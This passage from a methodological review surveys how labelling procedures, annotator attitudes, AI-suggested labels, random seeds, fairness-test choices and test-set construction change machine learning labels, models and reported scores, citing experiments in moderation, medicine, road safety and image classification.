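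Quality control is a more practical difficulty. Teams have long caught careless workers by looking for people who disagree with the rest, but a perspectivist who does this will remove the dissenters too. One substitute is to include a few items so clear that no attentive person could get them wrong. Evaluation is harder to fix. Fleisig and colleagues cite Plank's observation that most perspectivist papers still score their models against majority labels. Researchers can instead compare the predicted spread of answers with the real one, but this helps little when a system has to give a single answer.

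Perspectivists have often used demographic groups to explain who disagrees with whom. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) criticises most of this work for explaining disagreement by one characteristic at a time, such as gender or race, when people belong to several groups at once. Fleisig and colleagues add that demographics explain only part of the disagreement. In one hate speech study they cite, annotators' race helped predict their ratings, but gender and education did not. Annotators' use of social media and their opinion on whether toxic content is a problem helped a great deal. Fleisig and colleagues therefore propose looking for causes beyond demographics. They still want annotators from many backgrounds, because it matters that those people have a say even when they agree.

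Fleisig and colleagues doubt that giving each user a personal model would avoid the dispute, because a system that adapts to everyone may also support misinformation that a user already believes, and somebody must then decide where personalisation should stop. Personal models also can't settle a decision that affects everyone, such as whether a comment stays up on a public page. A team that keeps the full split of opinion, such as 40% against 60%, still has to choose the share at which it will remove the comment. Whoever sets that threshold makes the judgement that clearer rules would leave to whoever writes the labelling guide. But the team can change a threshold in an afternoon, whereas changing the guide means labelling the data again.

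Many sets of labels contain both carelessness and real differences of opinion, and asking the same people again can help separate them. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time, across four language tasks. Suppose that on a yes/no question each person slips with probability r on each occasion. Someone will then contradict themselves with probability 2r(1 − r), and two people who hold the same view will contradict each other at the same rate. So if annotators contradict themselves on 25% of items and each other on 25%, carelessness is enough to explain all the disagreement. If they contradict each other on 40%, carelessness can't explain all of it, and the rest could come from an unclear guide as easily as from a difference in values. The check works only if people have forgotten their first answers.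 If they remember and repeat them, they will look more consistent than they are, and carelessness will seem to explain too little of the disagreement.

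## Experiments that change how data are labelled

An experiment can test these predictions by giving the same items to two groups of annotators and changing one part of the task for one group. If annotators are assigned to the groups at random, a difference between the groups' labels that is too large to be chance must come from the change. The researchers can then train a model on each set of labels and check whether the difference also appears in the models' outputs. Several well-known studies stop before training a model, so they measure the effect on the labels and can only suggest the effect on a model.

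### The question annotators answer

A forum that bans obscene comments could ask annotators whether a comment is obscene, or whether it breaks the rule against obscenity. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the two questions get different answers, even when the rule bans exactly what the first question asks about.

The researchers invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building, and a comment policy for a forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they took 2,000 images or short texts and hired annotators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Twenty people per item answered a yes/no question about each of the three features without seeing the code. If someone said yes to any question,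 the researchers recorded a violation. Another twenty people read the code, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

Among people who answered only the questions about features, the average share recording a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than in the other group for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. Part of this could be because three questions give a person three chances to say yes. But for 11 of the 12 features, people were also more likely to report that single feature when they had not seen the code. The gap was widest where people disagreed. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the first group dissented, up to 63% received significantly different labels from the two groups, compared with 38% of all meals and 3.5% of all comments.

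Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap. Telling the first group what the labels were for, such as deciding whether clothes suit an office or school, did not remove it. It also made no difference whether people judged the violation before or after the features, or whether the question mentioned breaking the code or complying with it. The researchers suspect that annotators give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Labelling a dog a violation could get its owner into trouble, whereas labelling it "large" only describes it. Annotators who saw the code may therefore have treated a false alarm as worse than a miss and set a stricter threshold for finding a violation. The experiment did not test this directly.

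The difference carried over to the trained models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels, then tested them on new items, using the judgements of people who had read the code as the ground truth. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms. The loss in accuracy was about the same as from randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For the forum comments, switching to labels from people who had read the code improved a small language model's accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from replacing it with a larger model. This comparison is the least reliable, because the results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

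The test favoured the system trained on judgements about violations, since its own labels came from the same question. Balagopalan and colleagues defend this by arguing that a system meant to enforce a rule should reproduce people's judgements about violations. A school that wants its meal policy applied to the letter could reasonably prefer the feature labels and regard the other annotators as too lenient. Either choice is defensible, but it would be a mistake to collect one kind of label because it is cheap and assume it can replace the other. Detailed labelling guides do not prevent this mistake, because annotators who follow them usually decide whether a comment fits a definition of hate speech, which is still a question about a feature.

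### Screens and question order

Annotators can also answer the same question differently when only the screen layout changes. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 917 American annotators to one of five layouts for labelling hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets. Everyone read the same definitions. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout, and the researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on each of the five sets of labels.

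| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model's accuracy, offensive | Model's accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Hate speech, then offensive, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Offensive, then hate speech, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive for all | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
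| Offensive for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The accuracy figures are averages over ten training runs, measured on test labels pooled from all five layouts. They give equal weight to tweets with and without the label, so guessing would score 50%.

None of these layouts is a mistake, but one produced a quarter more hate speech labels than another. When annotators went through all their tweets once for each question, the question asked first got more positive answers. Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators were tired by the second round. They also suspect that the single-screen layout, which produced the fewest positive answers to both questions, is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks.

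The effect on the models was much smaller. Accuracy varied by 3 percentage points for offensive language and by just over 2 for hate speech. Models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so they had not learned anything like the separate rules in the experiment with invented codes. This is the expected result if most of the disagreement between layouts came from annotators' individual departures, which largely cancel out in training.

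Two models with the same accuracy can still make different decisions, so Kern and colleagues also compared the predictions directly. On hate speech, agreement between models trained on labels from different layouts ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The majority labels agreed less, at 0.48 to 0.60. It is hard to tell how much of that disagreement the layout caused, because no two groups used the same layout and majorities of only three people would often have differed even if they had.

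An earlier experiment led by Jacob Beck, a co-author of the later one, found a stronger effect of order. Annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate-speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The matching layouts in the later experiment differed by only 1.4 points. The single screen also produced more offensive-language labels than either order in the earlier experiment, but the fewest in the later one. A team can expect the layout to affect its labels, but these results are too inconsistent for it to predict how much or in which direction.

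### Who does the labelling

Experimenters cannot assign people their beliefs, so evidence about how labels depend on who gives them is mostly correlational. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), the study that Röttger and colleagues mention, had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and complete questionnaires about their attitudes. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings for each post.

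The strongest result was for posts that expressed prejudice against Black people. The higher annotators scored on a standard scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found these posts (a correlation of −0.57). Scores on the scale accounted statistically for about a third of the variation in ratings. Annotators who believed that hate speech does serious harm rated the posts as more racist (a correlation of 0.53). The annotators' own race mattered less. Black annotators found the posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

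The results were much weaker for harmless posts in African American English, a dialect that toxicity filters often flag wrongly. In the larger group of annotators, racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with ratings of racism, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in those ratings. White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts, although Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to find them more offensive. In the second study, where the posts could also contain swear words, conservative annotators rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist.

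Correlations like these cannot show that a belief causes a rating, but a team choosing where to recruit may not need to know the cause. If one platform's workers score higher on the racism scale than another's, the team can expect them to give prejudiced posts lower ratings, whether because of the belief or something that accompanies it. The size of the gap depends on the instructions, though. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for personal reactions, and acknowledge that a detailed definition might have reduced the differences. They did not train models on the ratings of different groups.

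Disagreement between annotators also affects how accurate a finished model appears. An ordinary test gives a model full credit for matching the majority. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) left the training labels unchanged but gave the model credit for each annotator whose settled opinion it matched.

To find the settled opinions, they first had to remove people's slips. A set of 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw includes about 100,000 labels from people who had seen the same comment before. Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. Setting 2r(1 − r), the chance of a contradiction, equal to that figure gives a slip rate r of about 0.176. If six annotators in ten call a comment toxic, the formula for random flips, h + r(1 − 2h) = 0.6, then gives the share h whose settled opinion is "toxic":

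h = (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) ≈ 0.65

A model that calls the comment toxic disagrees with about 35% of people, but the ordinary test would mark it as correct.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a model built on a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition. They measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against settled opinions. Recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499, while precision barely changed. A hypothetical model that always gave the majority's answer would have scored only 0.734 against settled opinions, so making this model better at predicting the majority would hardly have helped. A model whose scores followed the share of people who object could rank comments better, but any decision to keep or remove a disputed comment would still go against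 some people's opinions.

The same correction made little difference on tasks with clearer answers. A hypothetical model that always matched the majority would agree with 99.7% of settled opinions about which meaning of a word a sentence uses, and 91.1% about what everyday photographs show, but 79.5% about adult content on web pages and 62.6% about the credibility of articles. These numbers depend on how the researchers estimate slips. A second method, for data in which nobody labelled the same item twice, gives an AUC of 0.806 on the Jigsaw comments instead of 0.734, and the credibility figure was calculated only with that method.

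The correction also assumes that every settled opinion is valid, which suits descriptive labels. When labels are prescriptive, some settled opinions are consistent misreadings of the guide, so the ordinary test may be closer to what the site needs.

Newer models still have trouble recognising which comments divide people. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), fourteen recent commercial models had AUCs between 0.840 and 0.905 on a content moderation task. But a model's confidence was essentially uncorrelated with how much people disagreed, so a site that sends only low-confidence cases to human moderators would miss many contested ones. Breaking the decision into small questions and measuring how much the answers varied gave a better indication of human disagreement, with a correlation of 0.60.

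### Labels that a machine suggests

Many annotators now check a machine's labels instead of writing their own. Munir and colleagues warn that people tend to confirm any suggestion that looks plausible because disagreeing takes more effort. Two experiments from 2025 test how strong this tendency is.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for themes such as family influence or mistrust. Five annotators labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. A control group worked unaided, while the other groups saw suggestions from the language model GPT-4 as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as labels already highlighted. The preregistered study had 410 participants across all conditions.

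Without suggestions, annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have proposed. With suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were presented. Highlighting the labels in advance also raised the share on which all five annotators agreed with GPT-4 from 8% to 38%. A team that judged its labels by agreement would have seen this as an improvement. The suggestions saved no time, although annotators who saw them also had to answer a question about how helpful they were.

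Some of the changes would have altered a study's conclusions. Unaided annotators found only 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making data the rarest personal motive. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as plain text, annotators found 19, and data tied for second most common.

The effect on GPT-4's test score was just as large. Schroeder and colleagues measured its F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against the labels it had helped to produce, although its answers were the same both times. Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its suggestions. A second model would not have been a good check on the first, because Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, well above its 0.44 against those of unaided annotators. The two models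 apparently shared an interpretation of the themes that the unaided annotators did not.

The experiment cannot show whose interpretation was better. The themes are open to judgement, and GPT-4 may have pointed out things that hurried crowd workers had overlooked. Annotators who saw suggestions did no worse on a few questions with clear answers. But a team cannot use labels that GPT-4 has influenced to measure how well GPT-4 matches independent human judgement, even if those labels are better.

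In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 Americans a task with right answers, checking greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure "according to the AI", and had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the errors, and they scored people on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

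Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The extra work made them reject fewer suggestions, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to click "incorrect", but this difference disappeared in an analysis that accounted for differences between participants. Making the first three suggestions all correct or all incorrect had no clear effect on later answers, and neither did a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants.

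Participants' attitudes to AI made more difference. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and those who viewed it more favourably accepted more of the wrong figures. Beck and colleagues did not assign these attitudes, so some other difference between participants could explain the pattern, but the pattern held after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

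Participants also caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They spotted 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of figures that violated the definitions in the instructions. If five people checked each figure independently, a majority vote would catch about 96% of the misspellings but only 18% of the definition errors. The data set would therefore look clean but still contain most of the machine's definition errors. Missing these errors is a plain mistake, and better training in the definitions might make it less common.

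Everyone in this experiment saw suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the errors people would have made alone. Schroeder and colleagues had a group that worked without suggestions, but no correct answers to check the labels against. Neither team trained a model on the resulting labels, but the theory of label noise suggests that such a model would learn the errors annotators had accepted in common. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, which found that errors were more systematic when people corrected a machine's suggestions and more random when they worked alone.

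### Expert labels

Even when experts rather than crowd workers label the data, a model's output can depend on which expert it learned from. *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024) describes an AI tool that looks for signs of a common skin cancer in magnified images. The researchers trained it once on the labels of a single dermatologist and once on the consensus of several. The two versions found the same set of visual patterns in only 55.5% of the test images, and in almost 13% they differed on two or more.

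The tool was 96.7% accurate at deciding whether a growth was this cancer and 82% accurate at detecting the patterns, so the choice of expert may matter less for the diagnosis than for the patterns the tool detects to support it. A doctor who relies on the patterns to check the diagnosis would still see different evidence from each version. Some of the disagreement could come from chance, since two training runs on identical labels rarely produce identical models.

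Labels set by expert consensus can still be wrong. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) discusses the classification of bone marrow cells, on which trained pathologists disagree enough to affect patients. A model can match 94% of the consensus labels for these cells without being right about 94% of patients.

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023; later published in *Medical Image Analysis*) measured how much uncertainty in the labels affects a test score. The study used photographs of skin conditions for which several dermatologists had each ranked the likely diagnoses. The usual method combines the rankings with a fixed formula and scores the AI against the top-ranked condition as if it were certain.

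Stutz and colleagues treated the rankings as evidence about the diagnosis. They used a statistical model to generate many sets of probabilities for the possible conditions, all consistent with what the dermatologists had written. The label is secure if the same condition is the most probable in nearly every set. If the most probable condition varies between sets, an AI that matches the official label gets only partial credit. How much the sets vary depends on a number the researchers must choose to represent how much they trust the dermatologists.

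A large part of the data had uncertain labels, and the usual method greatly overestimated how well the classifiers performed. Scores moved by several percentage points depending on how far the researchers trusted the dermatologists, enough to affect which classifier looked best. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of things like cats and cars, the same approach found only 178 of 10,000 images with labels less than 99% certain, so the usual method is adequate for most everyday images.

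Nobody knows the right level of trust, so the method makes this judgement explicit and lets readers vary it. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it assumes that annotators err independently. Stutz and colleagues distinguish doubt that comes from the labelling, which more or better-trained dermatologists could reduce, from doubt that comes from the photograph. Adding dermatologists cannot recover what the photograph does not show, although a dermatologist in a clinic could ask questions or order a test. The rankings alone do not show which kind of doubt is present.

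Uncertain cases can also make an AI look closer to human experts than it is. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) sorted skin cases by how much a panel of three dermatologists agreed. An answer counted as right if the panel's diagnosis was among the first three suggestions. In one of the two data sets, when the panel was unanimous, the AI was right in 82% of cases and dermatologists in 92%. When all three panel members disagreed, as they did in 41% of cases, the AI was right in 63% and dermatologists in 62%.

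Weighting each group by its share of the cases gives about 72% for the AI and 74% for the dermatologists, but the gap is 10 points on the cases where the reference diagnosis is most trustworthy. Where the panel disagreed completely, both scores partly reflect luck in matching a compromise diagnosis. Including those cases, and treating their labels like any others, changes how ready the system appears to be.

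### From labels to a filter in use

Only Sap and colleagues compared their annotators with a system already in use. In a pilot study, they obtained Perspective's toxicity scores for their 571 posts and checked whose ratings the scores resembled. For posts prejudiced against Black people, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on the racist beliefs scale, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. For posts in African American English, the scores were significantly closer to the ratings of women than to those of men, and significantly closer to the ratings of people who believe there is one correct way to use English than to those of people who do not.

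Jigsaw's annotators may have held similar beliefs, which Perspective then learned, but Sap and colleagues had no measure of those annotators' beliefs. Another possible explanation is that Perspective relies heavily on rude words. A filter that did so would give low toxicity scores to politely worded prejudice, whatever its annotators believed. Retraining Perspective on labels from people with known beliefs would help to distinguish between these explanations.

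Balagopalan and colleagues ran that kind of comparison, and it is good evidence that a labelling decision can change what a model does. However, they invented the codes they used, and no real comment was removed because of them, so the experiment cannot show that labels caused any particular failure after deployment.

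## Experiments that vary the designers' choices

Researchers can also keep the labels fixed and vary other design choices, such as the type of model, the people it learns about or the way the team tests it. If the task and the raw data stay the same, any differences between the results must come from those choices or from chance in training.

### Two models of road deaths

In *Subjectivity in the Creation of Machine Learning Models* (2021), Cummings and Li varied the designers' choices using records of traffic accidents. They trained two types of model on each of two data sets, ranked the features of the accidents by importance in five ways, and got inconsistent results. They counted twelve judgements in the process. Their earlier project report, *Machine Learning Tools for Informing Transportation Technology and Policy* (2019), gives the details and lists eleven judgements.

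The larger data set covers 914,890 accidents in California and Washington, 2.6% of which killed or seriously injured a driver. One model was a logistic regression, a linear model that converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The other was a neural network, which passes the features through layers of adjustable weights and can represent more complicated patterns.

| Judgement | What Cummings and Li did with the driver data |
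|---|---|
| Which type of model to use | Used both a logistic regression and a neural network |
| Which features to include | Chose 16 of 248 |
| Whether to drop incomplete records or estimate the missing values | Dropped 53,481 records and estimated values in 660,675 |
| What level of statistical significance to require | Took the conventional 0.05 and divided it by the number of features |
| How many neurons to put in the network's hidden layer | Chose 10, after trying up to 100 |
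| How to divide the data | Used 68% for training, 12% for validation and 20% for testing |
| Which score separates severe accidents from the rest | Chose about 0.023 for the regression and 0.026 for the network |
| Which features count as important | Compared several rules, such as whether a feature at least doubles or halves the odds of severe injury |
| What to conclude when the rankings differ | Asked three people for their own reading |

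The other two judgements are the maximum number of training rounds and the rule for stopping earlier, which depends on the software.

A model that never predicted a severe injury would have been 97.4% accurate on these data but would have missed every severe accident. Cummings and Li therefore set each model's threshold so that its overall accuracy equalled the share of severe accidents it identified. The regression was then 72.6% accurate and the network 71.8%, so the type of model made almost no difference to accuracy.

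The choice of method made more difference to what an engineer would conclude about road design. The regression ranked the width of the median strip fifth of the 16 features, and wider medians were associated with fewer severe injuries. One of the methods for the network ranked it last, and by that method no feature of road design looked important. An engineer would have a case for spending money on wider medians under the first ranking but not under the second. However, all five rankings put the type of vehicle (motorcyclists were at higher risk) and the driver's sobriety among the top four features.

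The second data set was much smaller, with 310 pedestrians hit by vehicles, 26 of whom died. Slides from the same project, Cummings's *Machine Learning Tools for Informing Transportation Technology Design* (2021), show the analysis repeated with two more features, the day of the week and the accident's position relative to a junction. The importance of the speed limit changed a great deal.

| Ranking method | Rank of speed limit among 16 features | Rank among 18 features |
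|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of accuracy when the network has to do without the feature | 12 | 2 |
| Average weight in a simple network | 3 | 2 |
| Average weight divided by its variation between training runs | 6 | 1 |
| Weight divided by variation, multiplied by the loss of accuracy | Unranked | 2 |

The two extra features may not be the whole reason. The network's accuracy also differed, at 80% with 16 features and 67% with 18, and the results are unstable because there were so few deaths. In one run with 16 features, the network caught 85.7% of the deaths in the test set of 62 people, or six out of seven. Missing one more would have lowered the figure by 14 points.

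Three people then interpreted the five rankings of 16 features. An engineering student counted a feature as important if at least three rankings put it in the top five. The student's list included the pedestrian's age and weight and whether the driver had been drinking, but it left out the speed limit, so it would have given a city no reason to lower its limits. Cummings distrusted the unstable networks, relied on the regression, and concluded that safety work should target speed limits and pedestrian age.

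The student's rule is defensible for combining rankings that all deserve equal trust, but these rankings did not. Cummings also knew that earlier studies had linked speed to pedestrian deaths, so she could check against evidence from outside the data. Three readers are enough to show that interpretations can differ, but not how often. Cummings and Li kept most of the eleven judgements fixed, so their results do not show which ones matter most.

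### Running every combination

A *multiverse analysis* tests how much a result depends on the analyst's decisions. Psychologists introduced the method in 2016, after many published findings had failed to replicate. The analyst lists the decisions and the options for each, runs every combination, and reports the whole range of results instead of one. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) adapted the method to machine learning, focusing on whether a system treats groups equally well.

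An invented example with two choices shows why the combinations matter. Suppose a model identifies people with public health insurance, and the test data contain 1,000 such people: 800 from group A, 150 from group B and 50 from group C. The team has to choose a low or a high threshold, and decide whether to compare group A with everyone else or all three groups with each other.

| Threshold | Found in A | Found in B | Found in C | Gap between A and everyone else | Largest gap between any two groups |
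|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 640 (80%) | 120 (80%) | 20 (40%) | 10 points | 40 points |
| High | 400 (50%) | 54 (36%) | 16 (32%) | 15 points | 18 points |

A team that merges B and C will find the low threshold fairer, because the good result for B hides the bad one for C, while a team that keeps them apart will find the high threshold fairer. An experiment that varied only the threshold, or only the grouping, would not show that the two choices interact.

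The real grid used US Census Bureau survey data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000. It had nine design decisions with two to five options each, including whether to give the model data on race, whether to sort ages into bands, and which of four model types to train. Simson and colleagues trained a model for each of the 61,440 combinations and scored it by its *equalized odds difference*. They measured the largest gap between any two racial groups in the true positive rate (the share of insured people the model identifies) and in the false positive rate (the share of uninsured people it wrongly marks as insured), then took the larger of the two gaps as the score. A score of 0 means equal treatment by this measure, and 1 is the worst possible result.

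The designs' fairness scores covered the entire range from 0 to 1. Accuracy ran from 42% to 72% and correlated only weakly with the fairness score (0.19), so a team that chose its design by accuracy would have learned little about fairness.

Most of the variation in fairness came from how the data was split into training and test sets, a decision that few people would connect with fairness. A team can split the data at random, or it can keep the proportion of insured people, of each racial group, or of both the same in the two sets. This decision accounted for 37.5% of the variation, its interaction with the threshold for treating people as uninsured for another 31.3%, and the threshold alone for 8.1%. Treating only the lowest-scoring tenth of people as uninsured gave the least fair models under one way of splitting the data and, on average, the fairest under the other three. The type of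 model had no comparable effect of its own.

Part of this spread is probably an artefact of very small groups. The smallest racial group made up about one in 10,000 people in the training data. If the test set includes only one insured person from a group, the group's true positive rate can only be 0 or 1, and a measure based on the largest gap between groups will depend heavily on that person's result. The method of splitting the data may matter so much because it affects which members of these groups are in the test set. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five different random splits and got similar results, but the small groups were just as small each time.

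Simson and colleagues also tested each model in 28 ways without changing the model itself. They varied whether to merge the minority groups, whether to leave some groups out, and which part of the population to use, such as a single county. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst fairness scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 in the standard test and 0, the best possible score, in another. They call picking a test for the score it gives "fairness hacking".

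Simson and colleagues included some unreasonable options, such as excluding minority groups, which they strongly discourage but included because researchers do it. The full range therefore shows what a careless or dishonest team could report, and competent teams acting in good faith would probably differ by less. They also analysed only one prediction task, and do not claim that the same decisions would matter most elsewhere.

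There is some evidence that real teams make different choices, at least in research. *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) reviews how researchers prepare data in papers on fairness. Many papers did not document the steps, and the steps varied considerably among those that did. In a case study, the differences significantly affected fairness scores. Simson has also tried letting members of the public choose among the options.

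A team rarely needs to run a full grid, which takes a lot of computation. When Simson and colleagues analysed random samples of about 600 designs, 1% of the total, the estimates of how much each decision mattered correlated at 0.996 with those from the full grid. The samples were much less reliable for ranking the minor decisions.

### Models that pass the same test

Two teams that made all these decisions the same way could still get different models, because training usually starts from random numbers. The computer generates these numbers from an arbitrary value called the *random seed*. A different seed leads to a different model, often with the same test score.

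D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Let P stand for data of that kind, Q for the data the model meets in use, and R(f) for the average error of a model f. Underspecification becomes a problem when two models satisfy

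R_P(f₁) ≈ R_P(f₂) but R_Q(f₁) ≠ R_Q(f₂)

An ordinary test measures only R_P, so the team cannot use it to choose between the two models. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has more than one solution (x, y), including (3, 7) and (8, 2), and gives no basis for choosing between them.

Enni and Assent (2021) point out in *Learning by Design* that designers always have to add some preference of their own, because many models fit any given data set. Designers can express a preference by choosing a type of model, but the choice may not have the intended effect. Enni and Assent describe a kind of image network whose designers expected it to recognise objects by increasingly complex shapes. Later experiments showed that such networks relied heavily on texture.

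D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a fault in the data that misleads every model. In one example of such a fault, a model for diagnosing skin cancer learned to rely on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious growths in some photographs. The marks did predict cancer in those photographs, so any model that made full use of the data would have relied on them. Retraining with different seeds can help to tell the two problems apart. If all the models fail in the same way, the data or the task is probably at fault, but if only some fail, the data allowed a better solution that the training process did not reliably find.

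D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between models, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the damaged ones. A larger network, first trained on 300 million other images, was more accurate throughout, but its accuracy still varied much more on damaged photographs than on ordinary ones.

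The medical results are closer to real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random seed in the last stage of training. The versions differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them predicted probabilities that matched the actual rates of disease about equally well for the four familiar camera types but behaved very differently on the new one, so a clinic with that camera could get very different results depending on which version it received.

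Ten versions of a model for skin conditions also differed in their accuracy for people with particular skin types. The researchers tested four skin types, and chance could explain the variation for three of them. For the other, a darker type with 798 test images, variation this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Testing four types makes such a result more likely, so this is weak evidence, and the researchers describe it as exploratory.

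The random seed also affected how much language models relied on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT from scratch and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They then checked whether the models rated sentences such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". In some models, the answers followed the real share of women in each job closely (a correlation of 0.7), and in others only loosely (0.3). All the models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the similarity task.

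The choice of seed is neither a judgement call nor a mistake, because designers have no reason to prefer one seed over another. They also could not have known in advance which seed would work better with a new camera. They did decide what to test before release, and in these experiments only an extra test revealed the difference between models. If the eye-disease model failed in a clinic, the decision to examine would be the one not to test it on that clinic's camera. The experiments show that models can differ in ways that matter to a clinic, but they involved no patients and so do not show that anyone was harmed.

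### Choices in building the test

Designers also decide which examples go into a test. To measure the effect of this choice, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and period, and gave workers hired on the same marketplace nearly the same instructions. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

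To find out why, Recht and colleagues varied one step of the procedure. At least ten workers had judged whether each candidate photograph belonged to a given class, such as a breed of dog. The researchers used three different rules to choose ten photographs for each class, then removed by hand any that had wrong labels.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average share of workers who accepted the photograph | Change in models' average accuracy from the original test |
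|---|---|---|
| Match the acceptance rates of the original photographs | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Sample from those that at least 70% of workers accepted | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take those with the highest acceptance rates | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same pool, yet the choice of rule changed accuracy by 14 points. That is about the gap between the best and worst networks tested, excluding the oldest design and a few models built to match it. Whether a company met a promise of "80% accuracy" to its customers could therefore depend on which rule it used.

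The order of the models hardly changed. On the version of the new test that matched the original acceptance rates, accuracy was close to

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

with both in per cent. A model that scored 80% on the original test would score about 69% on the new one, and a model that scored 75% would score about 63%. Anyone using the test to choose the better model would make the same choice either way.

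Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Give each photograph a difficulty, with average μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier a skill s. If difficulty follows a bell curve, the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Harder photographs raise μ and lower every score, but the classifier with more skill always stays ahead. They present this as an illustration, and it depends on the classifiers all finding the same photographs hard.

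The choice of categories can also change a score. Högberg and colleagues describe a Martian terrain classifier that was 74% accurate with 14 terrain types and 92% accurate after retraining with 5. Merging types can raise accuracy even if the model has learned nothing new, because confusing two types in the same group no longer counts as an error. If such confusions made up 18 of the original 26 percentage points of error, the first model would already have been 92% accurate on the 5 types. The team could check whether retraining improved anything by merging the first model's answers into the 5 types and scoring them again.

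People who use a data set sometimes do not know that anyone made a choice in preparing it. Högberg and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Shimron and colleagues of publicly available MRI scans. The scans had been processed before release in undocumented ways that made the researchers' task artificially easy. The performance of a model built on such data dropped by 47% on newly collected scans. The processing may have been reasonable for the scans' original purpose, but leaving it undocumented was a mistake, because researchers who reused the scans could not know that their test was too easy.

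### When choices wash out

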